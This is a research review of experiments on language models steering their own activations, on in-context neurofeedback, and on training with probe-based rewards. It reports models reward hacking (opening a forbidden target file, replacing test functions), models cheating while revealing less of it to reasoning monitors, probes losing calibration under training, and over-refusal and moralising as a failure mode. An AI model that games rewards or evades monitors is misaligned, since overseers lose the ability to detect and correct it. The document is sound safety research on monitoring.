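The team first believed that nobody had given a model such tools before, but later added a note crediting an earlier experiment. In *Persistence and Introspection of Emotion Features* (April 2026), Sauers and colleagues let Kimi K2, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, steer itself with a sparse autoencoder feature. Kimi could call the tool as often as it liked, and each call took effect immediately. They prompted Kimi to compare how it felt with and without steering, to disregard the emotional content of the subject matter, and to give a score from 0 to 100. This is a more direct question about the model's state than anything in the Qwen study, but the only measurement is the model's own report.

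### Doses too large to undo

In early versions of free play, the models often took such large doses of steering that they could no longer call clear_effects, the only tool that could stop it. The steering continued, and the models produced repetitive and sometimes distressing text.

The tool that stops the steering is harder for the model to use than the one that starts it. The model writes the start command while working normally, but it has to write the stop command after the vector has disturbed it, and a tool call has to be exact. If the call takes 20 tokens and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it succeeds in about 82% of attempts. If a large dose lowers the accuracy per token to 80%, it succeeds in about 1%. Each failed attempt also stays in the model's context, which makes the next attempt harder.

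The team's solution was a separate monitor that watched the model's output. They called it a "trip sitter", after the sober friend who looks after people taking drugs. The first time the text degraded, the monitor removed all active steering, and the second time it ended the run. In one published transcript, Qwen3-8B over-steers itself and gets stuck repeating the same text, and the monitor intervenes.

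The monitor could do what the model could not because it ran outside the steered network and did not depend on it. The second step also matters because, after the first intervention, the conversation still contains the broken text and the cache still contains steered entries, so the model may break down again even without another dose. It may also take another dose. But the monitor responds only to visibly degraded text, so it would miss a dose that changes what the model does while leaving its sentences fluent.

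The runs on the transcript site, UK AISI's *Machinic Psychopharmacology* (2026), come from the fourth version of the experiments, dated 19 May 2026. By then the monitor was cutting short the worst episodes, so those runs show how the models behaved under supervision. The early runs are the better guide to what happens when a model controls its own steering alone.

### What the models chose

In free play, both models most often chose the creative, focused and curious vectors, each about twice as often as any of the rest. A model's first choice can depend only on the vectors' names and descriptions, since nothing has steered it yet, so its later choices are more informative. Qwen3-8B took repeat doses far more often than Qwen3-32B, and it returned to some unpleasant vectors, such as melancholic, in larger amounts than to several pleasant ones.

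The placebo runs show that the steering caused part of this. Unpleasant vectors made up roughly three times as large a share of Qwen3-8B's choices with real steering as with a placebo, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Qwen3-32B showed no clear difference.

UK AISI leaves open whether the smaller model preferred these vectors, was testing whether they cancelled other effects, or was doing something else. Positive feedback, in which each change pushes the system further from where it started, could also explain the behaviour without any preference. Steering a model toward melancholy makes words about melancholy more likely, and in free play one of those words was the name of a tool, so steering itself once could have made the model more likely to do it again.

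After choosing the anhedonic vector, which represents an inability to feel pleasure, the models chose the blissful one 3.8 times as often as its overall popularity would predict. This happened only ten times, so it is weak evidence that they were correcting their state.

The models' accounts of their experiences are even weaker evidence. In the placebo runs, the models often acted intoxicated in a very human way, although nobody had changed their activations. Their context included the name of a drug, and their training text includes many descriptions of what people on that drug say. The same doubt applies to Kimi's scores unless a comparison with a sham tool shows that they depend on the steering.

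### How well the models recognised a vector

The recognition test removed these cues. The software labeled the vector "d1" to hide its identity and wrote the conversation up to the final question, with an empty pair of brackets in place of the model's reply. It steered the model over that text, then stopped steering and gave it ten possible vectors to choose from. The model had written nothing under steering, so it couldn't identify the vector from intoxicated prose of its own.

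When the steering was also cleared from the cache, both models performed at about chance, which is 10%. Leaving the cache intact added 8.2 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 14.3 for Qwen3-32B, so the larger model gave the right option a probability of only about a quarter. For that result, the prompt included an essay arguing that language models can introspect, and the essay accounted for 4.5 of the 14.3 points.

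The doses were also favourable. The team had used a small recognition test to set each vector's default dose at the level the models identified best before the quality of their text declined. The gains would probably be smaller at other doses.

Recognition varied widely between vectors, and the two models tended to do well on the same ones. The steered cache added an average of 14 points for pleasant vectors and 5 for unpleasant ones in Qwen3-8B, and 18 and 12 in Qwen3-32B. With one of the invented drugs, it made the larger model less likely to pick the right answer. A model deciding for itself when to call clear_effects would most need to recognise the unpleasant states, which the smaller model could barely tell apart from the rest.

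When the models wrote freely under steering and then described the vector in their own words, the cache made almost no difference. The steered text probably already contained whatever clues the models could use.

### Ordinary problems and a user who rejects every answer

The team offered a shorter list of vectors for the task setting. Most had names that suggested better work, such as "focused", but "dumbed down" and "ego death" did not. The models first worked on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In about 1,000 runs where steering was optional, neither model used it.

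When the prompt required Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B to take a vector, they complied almost every time and mostly chose "focused" or "creative". Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by up to 42 percentage points, while Qwen3-32B's stayed between about 82% and 84%, whatever the prompt said about the tools. Neither model improved, which is less surprising given how the team made the vectors. The "focused" vector moves the activations toward those for stories with a focused narrator, and that procedure doesn't select for correct arithmetic.

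The team then made the task frustrating. A simulated user rejected every answer for five rounds, whether or not it was right, and in some runs the problem had no solution. The user's tone was neutral, aggressive, sarcastic or disappointed, with 75 runs for each combination of tone and type of problem. This changed the smaller model's behaviour considerably:

| Situation | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
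| Ordinary problems, steering optional | Never used | Never used |
| Ordinary problems, steering required | Accuracy down by up to 42 points | Accuracy almost unchanged |
| Rejected answers, neutral or aggressive user | Used in about 10% of runs | Used in under 10% |
| Rejected answers, sarcastic user | Used in up to 68% of runs | Used in under 10% |

The user's tone was the best predictor of whether Qwen3-8B would steer itself. Leaving the self-steering tools on in a product therefore gives users indirect influence over the model's activations. In control terms, a customer's sarcasm is a disturbance that changes how the controller itself behaves.

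Under frustration, Qwen3-8B's second most common pick was "dumbed down", which it had never taken in free play, and it took "ego death" surprisingly often. UK AISI calls the pattern self-medication and suggests that "dumbed down" may work like an off switch for a model under pressure. The comparison is complicated because the model chose from 40 options in free play but only a handful under frustration, and an option that is never picked from the long list can be picked often from the short one. These models also rarely gave a reason before calling the tool. In one of the clearer cases, the user doubted the model's finding that a problem was impossible, and the model took the honest vector and then repeated the finding a little more bluntly. The runs show when Qwen3-8B called the tool, but they don't show that steering relieved any frustration.

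### The team's caution about welfare

In the first experiments, the team steered the models without giving them a choice, and the recognition test still works that way. When steered with the desperate vector, the models produced text that sounded confused, helpless and scared. The researchers write that they "didn't feel great about" this, though they are very uncertain whether such models have any moral status. They changed most of the study so that a model was steered only when it requested it, and they see the monitor as a way to protect the model as well as fix broken runs. They see strong reasons to be careful about doing similar work at all on models more likely to have some form of conscious experience.

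They suggest that future studies require the model's consent in every experiment, give it a tool for ending the session, and interview it afterwards about what the steering was like. The study's results point to problems with the last two. The tool would fail, just as clear_effects did, if the model used it too late, so something outside the model would still have to monitor the session. The interviews would need a placebo group, since these models describe effects whether or not there were any.

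### Neurofeedback with example sentences

Without tools, a model can change its activations only through its ordinary processing. Experiments on this borrow a neuroscience method called neurofeedback. A person in a brain scanner might be shown a circle and told only to make it larger. The circle's size depends on some pattern in their brain activity. Nobody explains the pattern to them, but over many attempts people can learn to produce it. Researchers have used the method to reduce fear responses, and some people have learned to control the firing of a single neuron.

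In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted this for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. They put up to 256 example sentences in the prompt, each labelled 0 or 1. They set each label by averaging the model's activations over the sentence, projecting the average onto one chosen direction, and recording whether the result was high or low. The prompt did not explain how the labels were set, so the model had to infer from the examples what separated the two groups.

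The sentences described moral and immoral behaviour. One direction came from a probe that separated the two. The others were principal components, the axes along which the activations vary most, second most and so on. Most of these have no obvious meaning.

Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict the label of a new sentence, and did better with more examples. It did best with the moral direction. Among the principal components, it did better with those that accounted for more of the variation. It did much worse than an ideal observer of the activations could. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that a model can monitor only a small part of its activation space.

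They then asked the model to write a new sentence that would earn a given label. When it aimed for 1, its readings were higher than when it aimed for 0. The team measured the separation as

d = (average reading when aiming for 1 − average reading when aiming for 0) / typical spread within each group

so a d of 1 means that the averages lie one standard deviation apart. The separation grew with the number of examples. It was largest for the moral direction and much smaller for minor components such as the 512th.

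The requests also moved readings that the model had not been asked to change. Prompts that targeted a different direction were usually better at shifting one of the first few principal components than prompts that targeted that component. This is easier to explain if the model was changing what its sentences were about, which changed many readings at once, than if it could adjust each direction separately.

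### Privileged access

The main objection to the result is that the model can change its activations by changing what it writes, without access to the activations themselves. If the sentences labelled 1 are about helping people and those labelled 0 are about hurting them, anyone who reads the prompt can write another sentence about helping people.

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues made this objection in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (September 2026), using the philosophical idea of privileged access. People normally know that they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, whereas everyone else has to infer it from signs. For a language model to have privileged access to a quantity, Aoki and colleagues require that the model can work it out because its internal state encodes it, and that someone who sees only the model's input and output cannot reliably do so.

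Models' reports of their own temperature, the setting for how randomly the software picks tokens, are an example of reports that fail this test. Some models can say whether their temperature was high or low, but Song and colleagues found that these reports follow the style of the text. A model that has just written a "crazy" sentence reports a high temperature at almost any setting, and a different model that reads the sentence guesses the temperature just as well.

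Ji-An and colleagues also ran a version in which the software supplied the final sentence, so the model could not choose its words. Aoki and colleagues argue that this does not remove the problem. After reading the labelled examples, the model may prepare to write something kind, and that preparation could show up in its activations while it processes the supplied words.

Their own test removed the examples and told the model to output the same sentence on every turn. After each turn, the model received a score between 0 and 100, which it had to maximise over 50 turns. The score came from a probe for sentiment, morality or truth, but the prompt did not mention this. A positive probe reading gave a high score in the first condition, a negative reading gave a high score in the second, and scores were random in the third. A model that could control the reading would raise it in the first condition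 and lower it in the second.

The sentiment probe's average reading in the middle layer rose in all three conditions, even when the scores were random. Repeating a sentence 50 times in a scoring game evidently changes how a model processes it, whatever the scores mean. Without the other two conditions, researchers could have mistaken this drift for control.

Aoki and colleagues then compared the first two conditions at the final turn, across four Llama and Qwen models, three probes and five depths. For each combination, they tested both the probe's reading and the model's own judgement of the sentence, such as whether it was positive or negative. The difference was statistically significant in the expected direction in 45 of 120 comparisons, far more than chance would produce. But all the effects were small, and those on the probe's reading were less than half a standard deviation. The effects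 also varied by probe, with 24 of the 45 significant results from the sentiment probe and only 8 from the truth probe.

The sentiment result may have a simpler explanation. Because the readings drifted upward, rewarding positive readings would tend to produce high scores, and rewarding negative ones would tend to produce low scores. A conversation full of high scores could make the sentence seem more cheerful without any attempt at control. The models also failed to repeat the sentence exactly in about 6% of turns, so differences in wording could have affected the readings too.

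### Giving the pen to another model

Aoki and colleagues showed that word choice could explain the earlier result, but not that it did. In October 2026, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues tested directly whether it did in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*. They separated two roles that a single model had played before. A writer model produces the sentences, and a subject model reads them. The subject's activations determine the score that the writer sees. If a model has some inside knowledge of its own activations, it should move its own score further than another equally skilled model can.

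Both roles matter to the comparison, because some writers are better at the game and some subjects have readings that move more easily. The team estimated these tendencies from pairs of different models:

effect of writer W on subject S ≈ average effect + skill of W + ease of moving S

Suppose the average effect is 5 points, and one model is 6 points better than average as a writer and 1 point easier than average to move. The formula predicts that it will move its own score by 12 points (5 + 6 + 1). A 12-point change would show only ordinary skill, but if the model moves its score by 20 points, the extra 8 are evidence that it used its own activations to choose its words.

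The team used 42 different scores and designed most of them to be hard to guess from the text. Some measured a random direction among the minor principal components, and others measured how sharply the activations change course from one token to the next. On each scale, 100 points cover nearly the full range of scores for ordinary sentences. For every session with real scores, the team ran another with random scores to account for drift.

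Over 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B moved its own scores by an average of 24 points in the requested direction, and Qwen3.5-27B moved its own by 11. The other three models tested this way stayed within one point of zero. But Gemma and Qwen moved other models' scores about as far as their own, and no model did significantly better on itself than the formula predicted. Gemma and Qwen had learned from the scores which kinds of sentence worked, even for measurements with no plain meaning. The weakest writers could not move Gemma's or Qwen's scores either, so the mere presence of scores in the conversation was not causing those two models to change their own activations much.

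The remaining possibility was that a model might process the same words differently depending on the scores. To test this, the team had the software fill in the same sentence as the model's reply on all 30 turns, so the model generated nothing. They told the model to raise the score in some sessions and lower it in others, then compared the two sets of sessions.

The comparison works by subtracting twice. Suppose that, in sessions with the instruction to raise the score, the reading ends at 54 with real scores and 52 with random ones. With the instruction to lower it, the reading ends at 52 and 51. Real scores raised the reading in both cases, by 2 points and by 1. Only the difference of 1 point depends on the instruction, so only that point counts as control. These are the team's results:

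| Model | Movement of own score, free choice of words | Control with a fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 24 points | 0.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 11 points | 1.8 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Not tested | 1.1 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, OLMo-3.1-32B | Within 1 point of zero | Within 0.2 points of zero |

Four more models, tested only with a fixed sentence, also stayed within 0.2 points. The last column adds the upward and downward effects together, so the contrast with free choice of words is larger than it looks.

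The three positive results are tiny but hard to dismiss. In both Qwen models, the effect appeared within the first few turns and lasted, whether or not the prompt explained how the software computed the score. Gemma's result is less secure because the effect appeared only near the end, and by the last turn it was present only when the prompt had explained the score. Gemma was better than Qwen3.5-27B at changing its score with words but worse at changing it without them, which suggests that these are different abilities.

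Baldelli and colleagues do not know how the effect arises. The model may use its cache, since it can attend to the stored keys and values for earlier copies of the sentence and to the score that followed each one. They also acknowledge that random scores might affect a model differently under the two instructions, and the double subtraction would not remove that difference. When they replaced the 42 scores with safety monitors, no model learned to lower a monitor's score on average.

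Their results fit both earlier studies. Models in a free-writing task can move their readings a long way, as Ji-An and colleagues found, and the words they write explain at least much of that movement, as Aoki and colleagues suspected. The two stricter studies also agree on Qwen3-32B, which produced few significant results in the first and showed no control in the second. All three models with a measurable effect belong to newer generations and have at least 27 billion parameters, while smaller models from the same generations showed none. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, but they are a reason to repeat the test on larger models.

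### Instructions to think about something

A model can also change its activations when told what to think about. Aoki and colleagues point to an experiment by Lindsey in which models copied a fixed sentence while the prompt told them to think, or not to think, about an unrelated word. Their activations aligned more closely with the word when they were told to think about it than when they were told not to. Baldelli and colleagues describe a broader study by Kowalski and colleagues, in which almost every model made a concept easier to detect when asked to think about it. Asking the models not to think about the concept only brought it back to the level it has when the prompt doesn't mention it.

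These shifts need no feedback, and it is debatable whether they amount to control. agastya, a student who researches introspection in language models, argues in a forum comment that a model told to think about bread has to represent that instruction, and that this representation already includes bread. A probe may therefore detect the instruction rather than a separate act of concentration. This objection applies less to the neurofeedback tests when the prompt does not say what the score measures, because the prompt then names no concept for the model to represent.

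For someone running a control loop, the size of a change and the traces it leaves matter more than whether it counts as introspection. A model with steering tools can change its activations as much as the tools allow, and the log records each call. A model that chooses its own words can also move a reading a long way. The words stay in the transcript, but a reader may not guess how they affect an obscure measurement. With the text held constant and no tools, the open models tested so far could move their readings by at most about two points in a hundred, and only this kind of change leaves no trace in the log or transcript.

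## Training a model on readings of its internal state

Unlike the controllers in the earlier sections, the slowest kind of feedback loop changes the model's weights. The model writes a batch of answers, a probe scores the activations behind each one, and the score becomes part of a reward. Training adjusts the weights so that answers with high rewards become more likely. The adjusted model then writes another batch for the probe to score.

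Changes made by training last without a steering vector. But training adjusts the same weights that produce the activations the probe reads, so it can alter the measurement itself, unlike a thermostat's heater, which warms the room without altering the thermometer.

In the usual form of this training, the software samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If a probe gave every answer the same score, the model would therefore learn nothing from it, even if that score was high.

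Developers have to decide how the probe's score enters training and which network the probe reads. They can treat the score as a fixed number attached to a finished answer, so that it influences only which answers become more likely. Or they can let gradients through the probe, so that the software also calculates how each weight affects the score and adjusts the weights to improve the score of the same text. The probe can read the model in training, a frozen copy saved before training began, or a different model that processes the same text.

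### A score that rises while quality falls

Suppose a company wants a model to give accurate answers and trains a probe on good and bad examples. The people who wrote the good examples were accurate and also cautious in tone, so the probe responds to both:

score = 0.4 × correct facts + 0.6 × caution

Each quantity runs from 0 to 10. Training on this score might go as follows.

| Training step | Correct facts | Caution | Probe score |
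|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 7 | 6 | 6.4 |
| 200 | 6 | 9 | 7.8 |
| 300 | 5 | 10 | 8.0 |

The answers improve for the first 100 steps. After that, caveats start to replace facts. Between steps 200 and 300, the answers lose a fact, which lowers the score by 0.4, and gain a point of caution, which raises it by 0.6, so the score still goes up.

The probe may have worked very well on its original examples, because accuracy and caution went together in them. Training breaks that link by favouring whatever raises the score. This is an example of Goodhart's law, a principle from economics that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Here, only someone who counts the facts separately will notice the problem.

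### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Goodfire, a company that builds tools for reading neural networks, has used such a loop to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. Checking claims by web search is too expensive to do throughout training, so Prasad, Watts and colleagues trained probes to imitate a fact-checker and used their outputs as the reward (*Features as Rewards*, 2026). They call the method reinforcement learning from feature rewards.

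Google's Gemma 3 12B first answered questions that call for many facts, on subjects such as biology, law and history. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the individual claims in the answers and checked them with web search. The results were used to train two monitoring probes. One finds where each claim starts and ends, and the other estimates the probability that the claim is false.

When the second probe flags a claim, the software opens a separate context and asks the model whether it wants to maintain, retract or correct what it wrote. Two more probes then grade the reply, one for retractions and one for corrections. The reward is a product:

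reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original Gemma reads each reply and scores its legibility and relevance. The reward multiplies these scores by the probe score, so it is hard to earn a high reward from the probe score alone. If each factor runs from 0 to 1, a garbled reply with a legibility of 0.1 and a probe score of 0.9 earns at most 0.09, while a fully legible and relevant reply with a probe score of 0.6 earns 0.6. The team also wanted 60 corrections for every 40 retractions, and the software adjusted the weight on that target during training, forming a small feedback loop with the ratio as its setpoint.

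The grading probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma. Training can't change that copy's weights, so it can raise the score only by changing the text the copy processes.

The main result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations for the whole system, with the monitoring probes running and 32 candidate replies for every flagged claim. The retrained model by itself accounts for only 10 of the 58 percentage points. Inserting the replies into the answer accounts for another 35, because it makes the text that follows more accurate, and repairing the flagged claims accounts for 13. Much of the benefit needs no training, as Goodfire's own summary, *Features as Rewards*, reports a 24.9-point reduction from inserted replies even with the original model.

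The savings are easier to attribute to the probes. Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost $3,818, whereas having Gemini grade every reply would have cost about $344,000.

The training had few measured side effects. The trained model still made about 63 factual claims per answer, so it had not reduced its errors by saying less. Its score changed by at most one point on nine of ten standard benchmarks and fell from 69.2 to 67.2 on the tenth, MMLU.

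Goodfire tested whether the grading probes still worked by using them to choose the best of 32 replies, once with activations from the frozen copy and once with activations from the trained model. The success rates were almost the same. Goodfire concludes that it was much easier for training to change the model's behaviour than its representations.

That conclusion rests on one training run of 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues accept that more training might change it. The same Gemini pipeline produced both the probe labels and the final grades, so a systematic error in it would affect both, although the team also audited results by hand. The monitoring probes flagged only 56% of the trained model's false claims, and the model handled 42% of those badly.

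### A maths task with a forbidden file

Goodfire's second study examined a form of cheating called reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the task's designers intended. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B a game in which it combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt contains only a range that includes the target, along with an instruction not to open a second file that contains the exact target.

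A correct solution on the nth attempt earns a reward of 0.8 + 0.2/n, so a solution on the first attempt earns 1, one on the second earns 0.9, and a failure earns 0. This rule does not penalize opening the forbidden file, and opening it makes an early solution more likely. Within ten updates of ordinary training, the share of games in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100%.

The team then subtracted a penalty based on a reading at layer 19, along a direction associated with forbidden actions. They took the highest reading in each game and expressed it in standard deviations from the average of 32 games played from the same prompt:

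new reward = old reward − 0.4 × standardised reading

The factor 0.4 is the controller's gain, though the software lowers it when rewards within a group hardly differ. Suppose two games both end in a first-attempt solution, one with a reading 2 standard deviations above the average and the other 0.5 below it. The first earns 1 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.2 and the second earns 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2, so training now favours the second.

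With this penalty, the model almost stopped opening the file within about ten updates, and by the end of training it solved 96–98% of games without opening it. A penalty along a random direction didn't have this effect. Discarding the games with forbidden actions worked in only one of three runs.

The 96–98% figure is weaker evidence of arithmetic ability than it seems, because the target was always the lowest number in the range, and a model that learned this rule no longer needed the file. Fel and colleagues count such games as honest because the model obeyed the instruction, but it may have relied on a quirk of the task.

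The change carried over to chess puzzles, where another forbidden file held the best move. None of the models had trained on chess:

| Training on the number game | Opened the chess file | Solved without the file |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary reward | 99% | 1% |
| Penalty read from the model in training | At most 0.4% | 48–60% |
| Penalty read from a frozen model | At most 0.4% | 71% |

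Fel and colleagues tested their methods on language models with up to 32 billion parameters and say it is an open question whether the results hold for frontier models. Booth writes in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that the tested models are roughly a three-hundredth of the size of frontier systems. He quotes Naomi Saphra of Boston University, who thinks the work could be a breakthrough if the gains justify the labour of finding and interpreting the patterns. Fel and colleagues thank her in the paper for commenting on the manuscript, so her view isn't wholly independent. Goodfire also earns money by renting out interpretability tools.

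### What happened to the probes

The number game also shows how much the two design choices matter. The team tested how accurately the original probe distinguished forbidden actions from permitted ones when the trained models processed old games. Its accuracy was 98% before training, where chance is 50%. After 150 updates with gradients through the probe, accuracy fell to 57%, compared with 87–90% in the other versions. A new linear probe trained on the changed activations reached 97–98% in every case.

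Fel and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained two models to give fewer harmful answers. The reward consisted only of the reading and a term that kept the outputs close to those of a teacher model. The last column below shows how well the original probe ranked harmful answers above safe ones, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model and training | Harmfulness of answers | Safe requests answered | Original probe |
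|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, untrained | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B, gradients through the probe | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |
| Mistral 7B, reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 0.71 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Llama 3 8B, gradients through the probe | 0.19 | 90% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 8B, reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 86% | 0.85 |

Using the frozen copy produced safer models without damaging the probe, but the models refused more requests. The team picked the least harmful version of each model that still answered at least 80% of safe requests and kept 95% of its original usefulness. Mistral was right at that limit. The team ran each setting only once.

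Longer training worsened the results in different ways. After 400 updates with gradients through the probe, the original probe's score for Mistral was 0.30, so it tended to rank harmful answers below safe ones. With the frozen copy, the answers eventually became long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which received low harmfulness scores but were of little use. As in the earlier numerical example, the sensor had not changed, but a good score no longer indicated a good answer.

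A probe can still work after the model's representation of a concept changes. Under the frozen-copy reward, the direction separating harmful from safe answers in Mistral turned by about 50 degrees, but the original probe's score fell only from 0.87 to 0.84. Checking whether a probe still works therefore requires testing its predictions, because the size of the turn can be a misleading guide.

### Penalising a model or discarding its answers

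Goodfire's frozen reader is one of several ways to use a monitor in training. *Steering RL Training* (December 2025) compared others on the same task. Qwen3-4B had to solve programming problems, but a loophole let it replace the function that tested its code. In every run without protection, the model found the loophole within about 100 steps. By the end it cheated on 79% of problems.

The benchmark tested two responses to a suspicious answer. A penalty subtracts from the reward, while screening removes the answer from training altogether. Each ran with several monitors:

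| Monitor | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | About 0% cheating | 0.9% cheating |
| Probe | No runs learned to cheat | 1 of 3 runs learned to cheat |
| AI judge | Gave some protection | 2 of 3 runs learned to cheat |

Penalties stopped cheating more reliably because they train the model against it, whereas screening only avoids training on it. If the monitor is inaccurate, though, penalties also punish honest answers, and the model learns less programming. The probe was only 80% accurate during training with the penalty, yet no run learned to cheat. One run did learn to cheat when the probe was replaced by perfect labels with 10% flipped at random.

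Three runs per setting turned out to be too few. Wong, Engels and Nanda repeated the programming task in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (November 2026), with ten runs per setting and twice as many training steps. This time they trained the standard probe on examples from outside the task. The model learned to cheat in most runs, whether the penalty came from that probe or from an AI judge.

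Random errors did less damage. Wong and colleagues calculate that, under a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, cheating earns an average of 0.8 points and an honest attempt about 1.25. A successful cheat collects 3.5 points but loses 3 in 90% of cases, for an average of 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8. An honest attempt always gets 0.5 for code that runs, gains 3 more in about 35% of cases, and loses 3 to a false alarm in 10%, for an average of 0.5 + 1.05 − 0.3 = 1.25.

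A real monitor makes systematic errors, and training can reinforce answers that trigger them. Its accuracy before training is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will work as a reward. A simulated monitor with 70% accuracy performed as well as or better than real monitors whose accuracy before training was at least 70%.

Wong and colleagues also scored the same answers using activations from the original and the trained models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard probe's scores were 0.24 lower with the trained model's activations, even though no gradients had passed through the probe. This qualifies Goodfire's more favourable results with detached scores. Such a shift can raise the reward only if the probe is applied to the model being trained, which is a reason to apply it to a frozen copy instead.

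A probe trained on cheating from this exact task worked much better. When the team repeated the three runs that had supplied its examples, none learned to cheat and the readings did not shift. In seven new runs, the probe also suppressed cheating, but its scores on identical answers fell by 0.32. The feedback loop had controlled the behaviour while the probe was losing calibration, which could not be detected from the cheating rate alone.

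### When the output already shows the cheating

An internal reading may be unnecessary when a programmer can check the answer directly. In one small experiment, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters did arithmetic graded by a faulty checker that also accepted a wrong answer printed in the prompt. The model soon copied that number every time. A probe could distinguish copied answers from honest ones almost perfectly, but comparing the answer with the number in the prompt did so perfectly and took almost no computation. Before the model began to write, the probe did little better than chance, so it gave no early warning.

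When the experimenter changed the checker so that a bare copy no longer counted, the model did the arithmetic instead of learning a subtler way to cheat. Training can reinforce only what a model sometimes produces, and this model never produced disguised cheating. One tiny model with one run per setting can't show how larger models behave, but the comparison is worth making before building a probe.

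The case for using probes is stronger for factual claims, which are slow and expensive to check, than for the number game. In the game, the log records which file the model opens, so a simple rule could have penalised opening it. Any advantage of the probe there would have to come from effects that carry over to tasks for which nobody has written a rule.

### Preventative steering

A model can pick up unwanted traits from training examples that look harmless individually. Persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy (agreeing with users whatever the facts), offer a way to deal with this. Researchers normally subtract such a vector from a finished model, but preventative steering adds it during training and removes it afterwards.

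Adding a sycophancy vector during training can keep the model from becoming more sycophantic. Suppose a model's sycophancy reading averages 2, and its training examples are typical of a model with a reading of 5. Ordinary training changes the weights until the reading reaches 5. If the software instead adds 3 units of the vector throughout training, the reading is 5 from the start, so training on the examples doesn't change the weights to raise it. When training ends and the software removes the vector, the reading returns to 2, but the model keeps whatever else it learned from the examples.

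| Vector added during training | Change the weights learn | Reading after removal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3 | 5 |
| 2 | +1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | −2 | 0 |

Training acts here like the integral term of a controller, which accumulates error over time, and preventative steering leaves no error to accumulate. The steering itself is open loop, meaning that it isn't adjusted in response to measurements. Real models won't match the table exactly, because it assumes that the vector has exactly the effect the weights would otherwise learn. If a direction predicted the trait without causing it, training would still push the weights toward the trait as much as before.

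Fel and colleagues tested the idea on OLMo 3 7B, an open model that becomes more sycophantic during preference training. An AI judge found signs of sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the training examples, so there was little to filter out. The increase probably comes from how the answers were paired. In most pairs, a large model wrote the preferred answer and a small model wrote the rejected one, and the large model is more than ten times as sycophantic. A model trained to favour the large model's answers may pick up that difference even when neither answer in a pair is sycophantic.

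Filtering the examples, penalising individual answers and inoculation prompting did not help much. Inoculation prompting asks for the unwanted behaviour in the prompt during training and drops the request afterwards. All three methods reduced sycophancy about as much as they reduced learning in general, which a lower learning rate would also have done. Preventative steering did better, with results the paper describes as moderate. Inoculation prompting, the prompt-based counterpart of preventative steering, had also given inconsistent protection in *Steering RL Training*, where some runs stayed mostly honest and others learned to cheat almost completely.

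The best method penalised the model for *relying* on sycophancy when it preferred one answer to another. The penalty is the square of

(change in preference per unit of the reading) × reading

If each unit of the sycophancy reading raises the preference by 0.5 and the reading is 2, sycophancy contributes 1 to the preference, and the penalty is 1. The model can still represent sycophancy without penalty if its preference doesn't depend on it. The penalty kept sycophancy near its level before preference training while preserving almost all of the gains in ability, and it also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. The original direction's ranking score for sycophancy fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a newly trained linear probe still had a perfect score.

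### Does training on a reading spoil it?

A model trained on readings of its internal state can learn to evade them. Booth reports that this risk has made such training taboo among some researchers. *Don't Fight Backprop*, The Cognitive Revolution's introduction to an interview with two of Goodfire's leaders, traces the worry partly to OpenAI's experiments with monitoring models' written reasoning. When training penalised the cheating that the monitors caught, models could keep cheating while revealing less of it in their reasoning.

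The critics' objection applies even if the training succeeds. A probe is useful for oversight because nothing has pushed the model toward a good score. Once training has rewarded low readings, a low reading can mean either that the behaviour has gone or that the probe has stopped detecting it, and overseers can't tell which from the reading alone. The training therefore removes some of the evidence that would have confirmed its success.

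Fel and colleagues reply that ordinary training also threatens monitors. The deception probes described at the start of this report support their point, since the probes' accuracy fell below chance after training that never used them as a target. Keeping a probe out of training therefore doesn't guarantee that it stays valid, but it does remove one source of pressure. The experiments that passed gradients through the probe show how strong that pressure can be.

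Frozen readers have the best record so far, but a frozen copy processes only the text that the trained model wrote. It has no access to that model's own activations, so it can't detect anything that leaves no trace in the text. This hardly matters for hallucinations, where the false claim is in the text, but it removes the advantage of an internal reading when a model behaves well for the wrong reasons. Goodfire's penalties on reliance avoid this limitation by examining the trained model's own computation, but this also exposes the probe's direction to the training.

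A developer can also train on one probe and keep another only for checking. In the harmlessness test with frozen-copy rewards, the original probe was used for checking, and its score stayed at 0.84–0.85. But when the team sent gradients through a probe that they refitted after every update, the original probe deteriorated too, although it was no longer the target. Two probes for the same concept read much the same information, so training that damages one can also damage the other. Placing the checking probe at a different layer does not reliably prevent this, because training through a probe at layer 19 weakened the original probes from about layer 6 upward.

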